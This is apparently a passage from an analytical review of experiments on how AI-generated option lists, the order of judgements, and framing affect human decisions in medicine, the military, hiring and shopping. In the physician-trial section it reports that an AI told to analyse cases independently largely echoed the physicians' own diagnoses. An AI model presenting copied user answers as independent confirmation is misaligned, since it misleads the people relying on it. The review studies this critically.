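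The drop from 90% to 80% could come from harder cases rather than from physicians using the AI's lists badly. Suppose the AI lists the best treatment in all 750 cases where physicians would have listed it themselves, and in 150 harder cases where they would have missed it. If physicians still choose it in 675 of the 750 cases, and in 45 of the 150 harder ones, they succeed in 720 of 900 cases, or 80%. A fair comparison of how people choose therefore has to use the same cases, with the best option on both lists.

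The average quality of a list is also a poor guide to its value. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas from language models, treats each new idea as a random draw of unknown quality. A company's success depends on its best idea rather than its average one. Similarly, three treatments scoring 6 out of 10 have a higher average than treatments scoring 2, 4 and 8, but only the second list contains an excellent one.

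A model may also miss an option because it has less information than the operator. Straitouri and colleagues allow for this in their work on the wildfire game, and give the example of what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. If the patient mentions a past reaction to a drug and nobody records it, the AI's list may leave out the safest alternative.

Designers can reduce the damage by letting operators add options. If physicians using the weaker AI's lists added and chose the best treatment in 30% of the cases where the list lacked it, their overall success would rise from 64% to 70%. Operators could also write their own list before seeing the AI's, then choose from both. If the physicians and the stronger AI missed treatments independently, the best one would be absent from both lists only 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of the time. In practice, both would probably miss it in the same unusual cases,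 and the combined list would be longer. Alternatively, the AI could give evidence for and against the operator's own hypotheses without recommending anything.

### Why a log of choices cannot reveal a missing option

Suppose a hospital uses the weaker AI for a year and stores every list along with the physician's choice. In 200 of every 1,000 entries the best treatment is missing, but these entries look like all the others because each shows three plausible treatments and the physician's choice. The hospital may know how the patient did on the chosen treatment, but it has no record of how the same patient would have done on one that nobody considered.

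If physicians usually choose the best treatment on the AI's list, an auditor who compares each logged choice with the listed alternatives will find few mistakes, even if the list leaves out better treatments. To find the missing treatments, the auditor needs information from outside the log, such as lists from physicians who haven't seen the AI's.

Straitouri and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, we cannot tell from observational data how often a prediction set harms people by leading them to answer wrongly when they would have been right alone. This is because nobody sees the same person make the same decision both with and without the system.

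The method starts with cases where the right answer is known and people have already answered without help. Suppose that in 60 of 1,000 such cases, the person was right but the system's set of options would have left out the right answer. These people would have been wrong with the system, so the harm rate is at least 6%.

The upper limit assumes that when the right answer is in the set, people are on average at least as likely to find it in a smaller set as in a larger one. In those cases, the system can't spoil more answers than it corrects. It can only correct answers that people got wrong alone, so if there were 200 of these where the set would have included the right answer, the system could spoil at most 200 others. The harm rate is therefore between 6% and 26%.

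An experiment can test this assumption. A stronger version, which applies to every decision rather than the average, would put the harm at exactly 6%, but no experiment can verify that version. Using either version requires records of people deciding without the system, which a hospital stops collecting once everyone uses it.

### A third option from a future self

An AI can also list a good option that the person would never have considered. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who were facing a major decision. Each participant named two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to AI avatars of themselves 30 years older, with an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. Each avatar described how one of the choices had turned out.

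For one group, the system also invented a third option based on the participant's goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering, and created an avatar for it. Eight of the 40 people in this group (20.0%) ended up favouring the third option. In the control group, one of 37 (2.7%) favoured something other than their own two options.

The control group had no contact with AI and saw no third option. The researchers asked them to think about the decision as they normally would and click a button when ready to continue. To choose a third option, they had to come up with one themselves. The comparison therefore shows that people adopt a new option more often when it is offered and promoted to them, but not that it matters whether the offer comes from an AI.

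The avatars probably accounted for part of the effect. Another group talked to avatars for only the two options they had named themselves, and 34.2% switched from one to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same kind of third option and vary whether it came from an avatar, a human adviser or a line of text.

The numbers are also small. The reported p-value of 0.019 matches a one-sided test, while a two-sided test gives about 0.03. If one fewer person had adopted the third option, the two-sided p-value would have been about 0.06. The study measured what people intended to do immediately afterwards, and it could not show whether the third option was a better choice.

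### AI agents that choose for people

An AI agent can also make the choice itself. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents make people's choices less distinctive (closer to what is popular) and less diverse (concentrated in a narrower range).

The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people had followed. An AI model repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. Both a generic agent and a personalised one, which had information about the user, favoured more popular pages. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. Both agents' choices also covered a narrower range of topics than the random picks, and the personalised agent's range was the narrower of the two.

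The second study compared agents with the actual choices of 348 people, who each selected 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. Its results were mixed.

| Compared with people's own choices | Distinctiveness | Range of topics | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | Much lower | Higher | Higher |
| Personalised agent | Higher | About the same | Lower |

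In this experiment, the researchers measured psychological diversity as the average distance between the chosen items' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the items. Neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, although the study's title says that AI agents do.

The same experiment tested a weaker form of AI influence. Some participants saw the items sorted by an AI, while others saw them in random order. Both groups could choose from all 150 items, and the sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. The AI agents affected the results much more when they made the choices than when they only sorted the options.

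The two studies raise the possibility that a model that favours common choices would miss the same unusual option for everyone, though neither shows that an AI would leave good treatments off a physician's list. If three physicians each list the best treatment 75% of the time and miss it independently, at least one of them will list it 98% of the time. If all three rely on the same AI list, which includes it 90% of the time, a second or third opinion doesn't raise that chance. The AI could therefore help each physician working alone but leave the team with fewer good options.

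### Restricting the actions of drone overseers

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) measured how people feel when an AI removes options. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on their group, the AI left one, two, four or all six actions available and greyed out the rest.

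People with only one available action were significantly more accurate and faster than everyone else. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People with one action also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. These gaps tended to grow over time.

The accuracy result follows almost entirely from the design. The right action was available to every group in all nine scored rounds, so people with one available action only had to click it. In the physician calculation, this corresponds to an AI whose list always includes the best option. If the AI had removed the right action in 15% of rounds, nobody with one available action could have been right more than 85% of the time.

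Among people with at least two available actions, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate. Feeling autonomous may have improved their accuracy, but people who understood the task better may also have felt more in control. Either way, the experiment gives designers a reason to consider more than accuracy, especially for jobs that people do for months rather than the roughly 40 minutes this task took.

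Participants in both experiments could see what the system had ruled out, because the greyed-out actions and the wildfire game's forbidden squares stayed visible. An operator who receives a finished list usually can't see which options were left out.

### The dispute over military decision support

This difference is central to a dispute about how armed forces should use AI. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI's best role is to generate options for people to choose from. Soldiers under stress can develop tunnel vision, or believe they have only two choices when there are more. A system that quickly offers several courses of action could correct this while leaving people responsible for the decision. They insist that the system must never offer only one option, because people would then treat it as an authority.

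Their evidence mostly concerns automation bias. In one flight simulator study, participants with an automated aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those without the aid noticed 97%. In another, three-quarters of crews with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down an engine even though the instruments showed that the other engine had worse damage. A quarter of crews with a paper checklist shut down the same engine. These studies support the warning about trusting machines too much, but neither tested a system that offers several options. The sepsis experiment did, and physicians who saw two or three treatments to consider made no better choices than those who saw a single recommendation.

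*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a different danger. An AI system searches through images and sensor data, ranks possible targets and discards most of them before a commander sees any of them. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this triage trap from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

The evidence for this is also thin. Talbert cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, spent little time on each proposed target, but acknowledges that these reports are politically contested. Another example is the 2003 Patriot missile crews who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft after trusting automated classifications. Talbert concedes that those crews could see the alternatives, which makes this a case of automation bias.

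The closest example comes from a training exercise Talbert took part in. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a disguised man leaving by a side exit and gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested he had left. This single anecdote shows how a system can hide an important possibility, but not how often that happens.

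Both sides reject systems that present a single option for approval, but they differ on whether offering several is enough. A system that suggests three buildings to strike satisfies French and Lindsay's rule requiring a minimum number of options, even if it leaves out waiting. French and Lindsay also want the system to challenge assumptions and expose blind spots. That would help if it worked, but requiring several options doesn't ensure that it will.

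Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when systems must show competing explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty. This could reveal options the software ranked too low, but not ones it never generated. To find those, commanders need access to the original data and enough time to examine it, as the analyst had in the exercise.

An experiment could test both positions. Officers would work through scenarios for which experts had agreed on the best course of action, and researchers would randomly omit that action from some of the AI's lists. They could then measure how often officers thought of it themselves, and whether a list of three alternatives made officers more or less likely to do so than a single recommendation.

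## How the order of judgements and information changes the decision

An officer's choice can also depend on whether they work out a plan before or after reading the AI's list. The order can vary in three ways. Either the person or the AI can judge first. The person can start with any of several sources, such as an AI summary or the documents behind it. The person may also have to make an intermediate judgement, such as whether they agree with the AI's label, before the final decision.

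Experiments often change two of these at once. For example, when a hospital makes doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, it changes who judges first and also makes the doctors commit themselves in writing.

### What order should do to a rational person

A rational person reaches the same final decision whatever order the evidence comes in, although the size of each step can differ. Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's chance of default at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A missed payment doubles the odds, and a warning from the AI triples them. The AI did not use the payment record, so the two count as separate evidence. The officer ends with odds of 6 to 9, or 40%, whichever comes first.

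An officer who sees the AI's warning first moves from 10% to 25%, a rise of 15 points. An officer who sees the missed payment first moves from 10% to 18%, and the warning then adds 22 points. Both officers finish at 40%, even though comparing only the two rises after the warning would suggest that the AI has more influence when it comes second. Evidence of an order effect therefore has to come from the final decisions.

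### Whether the person or the AI judges first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on this with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring at least 60%. One group saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other group recorded provisional diagnoses first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

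Veterinary radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its output first, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and in those cases they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. The two groups took about the same time, and the order made little difference to findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal.

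Fogliato and colleagues attribute the higher agreement among radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start to anchoring on the AI. But the radiologists who judged first may have anchored on their own answers, and we can't tell from the difference in agreement which group was further from the benchmark. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, following it more often helped only marginally, because those who saw its answers from the start also followed its mistakes. With about ten people in each group, a few unusually trusting or stubborn radiologists could also have produced part of the difference in agreement.

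The value of judging first should depend on how often the AI is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

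Each trainee with AI help saw six recommendations that matched an expert panel's answer and six misleading ones that contained an error. One group answered before seeing each recommendation and then answered again, while another saw the recommendation from the start. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.91 times the other group's odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, and 0.40 times its odds of copying the whole misleading answer.

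When the recommendation was correct, the odds of a right answer were 0.82 times as high for those who answered first. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so the difference could be due to chance, but answering first could still make right answers less likely. Yan accepts that the experiment can't show that the two orders work equally well when the recommendation is correct.

As an illustration with invented starting rates, suppose trainees who see the recommendation first choose correctly 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is correct. Yan's odds ratios would then give 56% and 77% for trainees who answer first. Answering first would gain them 16 percentage points on misleading advice and might lose them about three on correct advice. It would therefore improve overall accuracy if more than about one in six recommendations were misleading, compared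 with half in the experiment.

The benefit may come from effort rather than order. Trainees who answered first had to work through the problem and find a reason before they saw anyone else's, and Yan's experiment doesn't separate that effort from the timing of the advice.

#### A trial with physicians, and an AI that copied them

Physicians working with a more accurate AI did not clearly benefit from making their own judgement first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first worked with ordinary reference tools, then pasted their answers into the AI, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs.

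Physicians who started with the AI scored 85% on average and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers scored separately, physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians probably had more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

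The evidence for that advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps is weaker than it looks from the p-value alone. It was one of several secondary results, and the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals. Also, only the physicians who judged first saw the AI's comparison of the two analyses as a standard step.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers depended on the physicians'. They instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but in 14 of 29 sampled cases where the physician had judged first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. When the AI had not seen any physician's answer, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case in only one of 29 cases.

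A physician who receives such a list may take it as confirmation, even though part of it only reflects the answer they gave the model. The designer can prevent this by giving the model the case without the physician's answer and comparing the two afterwards. Language models can also react to the order of options within a prompt, so hiding the physician's answer removes only one source of bias.

#### When the planned order isn't the real one

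Radiologists in a large mammography study saw part of the AI's judgement before they opened the images. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the worklist showed whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal. Some radiologists used the viewer with AI support to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. One reason was that annotations from different viewers did not display well together when colleagues met to discuss a case.

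The researchers learned of this from radiologists and the vendor during data collection, and changed their analysis plan because simply comparing the two viewers would have mixed the effect of AI support with a difference between the patients. The worklist would also spoil a test of whether it matters who judges first, because a radiologist who has seen the word "normal" knows the AI's opinion before starting.

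### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Researchers can more easily measure how far people move towards an AI's answer when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with the AI's figure on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

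The researchers then modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's.

| | Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

When an expert had rated two images equally without help but the AI's estimate for one was 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate for that image tended to be about 8 points higher without a countdown and about 10 points higher with one. A separate measure of reliance also rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

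Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight on the AI as anchoring. However, if a person's estimate and the AI's are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the person should give each a weight of 0.5. The experts gave the AI slightly less than that. The AI's help also reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Since their unaided estimates were worse with the countdown, it may have been sensible to rely on the AI more when they had to hurry.

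The weights may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. Suppose an expert estimates 30% for an image in which half the cells are tumour cells. On a second look, the expert might well estimate closer to 50% without any help. A fairly accurate AI would also estimate about 50%, so the weight on the AI would include the expert's own correction. Hurried first estimates contain more random error, so this could also make the weight on the AI appear to rise under time pressure.

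The study gives more direct signs of harm around the threshold of 25% tumour cells that samples must reach for a type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 others, the expert moved in the right direction after the AI gave a correct estimate. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, but their average error was 28 points with it and 19 without. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look even without the AI.

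Every expert in this study made an unaided estimate before seeing the AI's figure, so the study can measure how much the figure influenced them, but not whether it would have influenced them more if they had seen it first.

### Reading an AI summary before or after the reviews

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did vary the order, using product information from Amazon, which shows an AI-generated summary of what customers say about a product. 278 people in the United States judged four products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

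For each product, participants read the seller's description and rated their attitude towards the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. They then read either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and rated the product again. Finally, they read the other source and rated the product a third time. The researchers randomly chose which source each person would see first, and kept that order for all four products.

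Every participant saw each combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews. To make the summaries comparable, the researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's text, so "easy to use" might become "difficult to use". Positive reviews had four or five stars and negative ones had one or two, but participants saw only the text.

The researchers measured how far each person's rating moved in the direction of a summary immediately after reading it. For someone with an average earlier rating, their model of attitudes is:

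shift = 0.387 − 0.232V + 0.503F − 0.362VF

V is +1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. F is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after. For a negative summary read first, the shift is 0.387 + 0.232 + 0.503 + 0.362 = 1.48 points.

| Predicted shift in attitude | Summary read second | Summary read first |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Negative summary | 0.62 | 1.48 |

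A negative summary moved people more than twice as far when they read it first than when they read it second. For positive summaries, the increase is only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance given the standard errors. The pattern is similar in the model for likelihood of buying, where a negative summary moved people 0.56 points when they read it second and 1.35 points when they read it first.

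The rating scale may explain part of the difference between the effects of positive and negative summaries. If the sellers' descriptions left most people with a good opinion of the products, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

Customer reviews shifted people's judgements about equally whether they came before or after the AI summary. When the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

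#### Whether the first source wins in the end

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on whichever source came first. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it combines the shifts caused by summaries and reviews. It shows that people shifted further in total when the summary came first, not that they ended up closer to whichever source they saw first.

Some of the change in the summary's influence would occur even if order had no effect on the final rating. Suppose a shopper averages the available information, giving the description and the summary equal weight and the reviews twice as much. The final rating is the same in either order. But if the summary comes straight after the description, it has half of the total weight so far. If it comes last, it has a quarter, so on average it moves the shopper's rating half as far. The reviews' share falls less, from two-thirds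 when they come before the summary to half when they come after it.

The real results partly match this example. Averaged over positive and negative summaries, the shift was 0.89 points when the summary came first and 0.39 when it came second, a drop of slightly more than half. But in the example, reviews also lose some influence when they come second, and in the real results they did not. So a general tendency for later information to count less can't explain the whole pattern.

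The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of the summary's influence on people's final attitudes. When the summary came last, its average effect of 0.39 points remained because nothing followed it. When it came first, its effect was 0.89 points, but the reviews that followed could undo some of that.

Reviews that contradicted the summary moved people 0.67 points further, on average, than reviews that agreed with it. This average includes people who read the reviews first, so the summary could not have affected their reaction to the reviews. Among people who read the summary first, the difference must have been about twice as large, or 1.34 points.

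Half the reviews contradicted the summary and half agreed with it, so on average the reviews moved opinion away from the summary by half of 1.34, or 0.67 points. That leaves 0.89 − 0.67 = 0.22 points of the summary's initial effect. By this estimate, the summary influenced final attitudes no more when people read it first than when they read it last. The estimate combines two models and is quite uncertain, so the small difference between 0.22 and 0.39 may mean nothing. Comparing final ratings directly would settle the question.

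Order would still matter for people who stop reading early. The experiment required everyone to read both sources, but a real shopper may see a negative summary and move on to another product. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links. For someone who reads only the summary, the full shift of 1.48 points would remain. Real summaries usually mix praise and criticism, though, so they may influence people less than the one-sided summaries in the experiment.

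#### Influence that people did not report

After each product, participants ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. In 27.8% of purchase judgements, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only 4.8%. The figures for attitude judgements were almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the summary's influence, which fits other evidence that people have limited insight into their own judgements.

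People ranked the sources by helpfulness, however, and a helpful source need not change a rating. A shopper who reads a negative summary and then four negative reviews may lower the rating after the summary and leave it there. They could still reasonably call the reviews more helpful because the reviews gave details and confirmed the problem. The 27.8% therefore probably includes some people who understood what had influenced them. People also had some sense of this overall, since they tended to rank sources as more helpful when those sources had changed their ratings more, although the correlation was weak.

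### Asking whether the person agrees with the AI

A system can change the order of judgements without changing what the person reads. A loan officer might see the label "high risk" and go straight to the decision, or first have to click "agree" or "disagree". In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) tested how such a question affects people's willingness to let an AI decide.

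Of their 192 participants, 43 were students at a graduate school for military officers and the rest were online workers. Each person looked at 21 images with labels from a simulated AI, without being told that it was right only 48% of the time. One group had to say whether they agreed with each label, while the other only acknowledged seeing it. Both groups then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. They had a fixed time for each rating, from 5 to 35 seconds. The researchers counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

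#### The law of total probability

If everyone either agrees or disagrees with a label, the people who delegate consist of those who agreed and delegated, plus those who disagreed and delegated. The law of total probability adds the two:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

With five seconds to rate, 70.97% of responses in the first group agreed with the label, and 59.66% of those led to delegation. The other 29.03% disagreed, and 13.89% of those led to delegation. The overall delegation rate was 0.7097 × 0.5966 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.464.

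If the people who had no question to answer had silently formed the same opinions and acted on them in the same way, they would also have delegated 46.4% of the time. They delegated 41.2% of the time, which is 5.2 percentage points lower.

The gap ranged from −0.052 to +0.005 across the seven time limits and was negative at six of them. Humr and Canan describe these gaps as clear violations of the law of total probability and conclude that the question increased trust in the AI, but they don't report a significance test of the gaps.

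The gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Each person rated three images at each time limit, so each group supplied roughly 280 ratings per limit. Each gap therefore has a standard error of about 0.04 and would need to reach about 0.08 to stand out from random variation. The average gap was −0.026, with a standard error of about 0.016 if every rating were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because ratings by the same person tend to be similar. The data are compatible with a small increase in delegation or with no effect.

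The result also depends on the cut-off the researchers used. They chose 75 because earlier studies suggested that people trust machines only when the machines are fairly reliable, and they report larger gaps with cut-offs of 50 and 60. Testing the original 0–100 ratings would remove the need for a cut-off and use more of the information participants gave.

### The quantum-probability account

Even if larger experiments confirmed that the question changes people's willingness to delegate, the effect could have an ordinary explanation. A person who has just clicked "agree" may want to be consistent, or may have studied the image more carefully to answer. The groups with and without the question would then have different probabilities of delegating. This wouldn't violate the law of total probability, which applies within each group and doesn't require the two groups to have the same probability.

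Humr and Canan prefer an explanation based on quantum probability, which borrows mathematics from quantum theory but doesn't require anything quantum to happen in the brain. In this explanation, people who have not had to answer a question may be undecided rather than secretly agreeing or disagreeing, and answering it forces them to settle on an opinion.

In the model, a person can reach the decision to delegate by way of agreeing or disagreeing. Each route has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives a probability. When people answer the question, they take one route or the other, so the two probabilities add up as usual. When they don't answer, the amplitudes add up first and the model squares the sum. Squaring a sum produces an extra term, just as (a + b)² equals a² + b² + 2ab. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two routes, the total becomes:

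P(delegate) = p₁ + p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) × cos θ

The angle θ determines whether the routes reinforce or weaken each other. In the five-second example, p₁ is 0.423 and p₂ is 0.040. Setting cos θ to about −0.2 gives the observed 41.2%. But cos θ can take any value from −1 to 1, so the same formula could have matched any result between about 20% and 73%. A good fit after the fact is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

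The simplest version of the quantum model, with two opinions and two possible decisions, makes a testable prediction that the chance of delegating after agreeing and the chance of delegating after disagreeing add up to 1. They add up to 0.74 in the five-second data, and they also fall well short of 1 for most of the other time limits. Humr and Canan acknowledge the mismatch and turn to larger models that allow more possibilities.

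Their final model mixes quantum and classical behaviour and has five adjustable parameters. It lets opinions swing back and forth before settling, whereas opinions in the classical model they describe drift steadily towards one level. They had difficulty fitting the final model to the shorter time limits, and they do not compare it with an equally flexible classical model fitted to the same ratings.

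The dispute is partly about which kind of model is easier to test. Humr and Canan accept that a classical model could match the results if its probabilities changed when people had to answer the question, but they object that such a model could match any result and so couldn't be tested. This criticism is fair if nothing else supports the changes in probability, but it applies almost as strongly to a quantum model with a freely chosen angle. Other measurements can also support the classical explanation, for example if they show that people who have to answer spend longer looking at the image.

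Other work on trust in AI has not settled the question. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (2023) reports an exploratory study in which a quantum model showed promise in predicting individuals' ratings of an AI's reliability early on, when the ratings fluctuated, but did less well once they became stable. Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, make a general case for using quantum probability theory to understand how people respond to AI advice.

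In 2014 the psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer, with two colleagues, used quantum probability to derive a stricter test, a prediction with no adjustable numbers. If people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who give the same answer to both should not depend on which question comes first. The prediction held closely in 70 national opinion surveys. In 2018, however, David Kellen and colleagues showed that classical models can produce the same pattern, so the prediction's success does not rule them out.

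Researchers could still use this test in an experiment with AI advice to check whether the quantum account fails. Some participants would say whether they agreed with the AI's label and then whether they would delegate the decision, while others would answer in the opposite order. Humr and Canan always asked about agreement first, so their data don't allow this comparison.

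## How framing acts on the person and on the AI model

Two officers can see the same facts in the same order and still decide differently because the wording differs. The best-known example of a framing effect is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, 72% of people preferred a programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Only 22% preferred the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die.

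Even in this example, the two framings may not be equivalent for every reader, because some people take "save 200" to mean "save at least 200". In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel found that the effect vanished when the descriptions made clear that the numbers were exact, but Christina Chick and colleagues reported in 2016 that it persisted despite similar clarifications.

### Forms of framing in AI output

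An AI system can frame its output in several ways, and some of them change more than the wording.

| Form | One version | Another version | Same content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | "Nine in ten such borrowers repay" | "One in ten default" | Yes |
| Accuracy or error rate | "Right in 83% of cases" | "Wrong in 17% of cases" | Yes |
| Advice or information | "Decline" | "Chance of default: 21%" | No |
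| Without or with a written rationale | "Decline" | "Decline, because of two late payments" | Only if the officer already knew about the payments and their role in the advice |

A "Decline" alone doesn't show how close the estimate was to the bank's cutoff, and the "Options to Avoid" in the sepsis experiment listed different treatments.

Keeping the content equal is harder when a language model writes each message from scratch. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), researchers had one model write explanations that presented the same verified fact about a product's sustainability in different ways. A second model, from another company, rated 99.2% of the explanations as faithful to that fact and none as contradicting it. But one kind of explanation also mentioned what similar customers do, which a shopper could reasonably treat as extra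 information.

### Success rates and failure rates

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, tested the effect of wording alone. He had 750 online participants act as recruiters and decide which of 15 candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades, work experience and test score, along with an AI's estimate of the candidate's chance of success. One group read estimates such as "80% probability of success", another read the equivalent "20% probability of failure", and a third saw both figures in a table.

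The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.307). Fewer than half of the participants passed both attention checks, but the effect was also not significant among those who did (p = 0.604).

Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about each candidate drew attention away from the wording. In an earlier experiment that did find a framing effect, people judged basketball players only by the percentage of shots they made or missed. He also cites a 2012 study in which the framing of an automated report changed whether Mexican participants intended to investigate possible fraud, but made no difference to American participants.

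Agreement may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the success wording made recruiters 10 percentage points more likely to invite each candidate. They would agree with the AI more often about candidates it rated above 50%, and less often about those it rated below. With equal numbers of each, the two changes would cancel out, and the agreement rate would stay the same even though recruiters had invited more people.

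Such a frame would have lowered the recruiters' evidence threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes. Comparing the number of invitations under each wording would detect this. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the wording did not noticeably change how closely people followed the AI when they had other information about the candidates.

### Written rationales

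A rationale can change decisions more than a reworded percentage can, because it gives the operator an argument. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided whether 48 proposals to a health equity competition met the minimum standard for the next round.

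The experiment compared three conditions for evaluators: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale was a plausible argument for the recommendation but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI help. When the AI based its advice on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. A rationale made no significant difference when the advice was based on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

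This pattern suggests that rationales persuade people most when they are hard to check. An evaluator can check a factual claim against the proposal, but can't do the same with a claim that the idea lacks originality. Mouse-click records give this some support. Evaluators who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale to examine. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to find grounds for rejecting it.

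#### Whether the rationales made decisions worse

The researchers judged the quality of these decisions by comparing them with the judgments of an expert panel. A false negative was a proposal that the evaluator rejected but the panel would have advanced, and a false positive was the reverse.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening both with and without rationales, and that the rationales added no further benefit. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper in which only the plain recommendations improved decisions. According to that version, rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and substantially increased false negatives.

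*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology firm Okoone, gives some of the figures. Evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75% of the time in both AI groups, and 54% of the time when they didn't see it. Evaluators would often have reached the same decision without the AI, so its influence is the difference of about 21 percentage points. If the two AI groups agreed with the AI about equally often overall, any extra effect of the rationale must have been concentrated in certain decisions, such as rejections.

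Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the false-negative or false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many good proposals were rejected because of the rationales. An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose the panel would advance 40 of 100 proposals. With plain recommendations, evaluators wrongly reject 8 proposals and wrongly advance 20. With rationales, they wrongly reject 16 and wrongly advance 12. They make 28 errors either way, but the rationales double the number of good proposals they reject. That could be acceptable in a search for fraud, where "rejecting" a transaction means checking it again, but it is more harmful in a competition meant to find unusual ideas.

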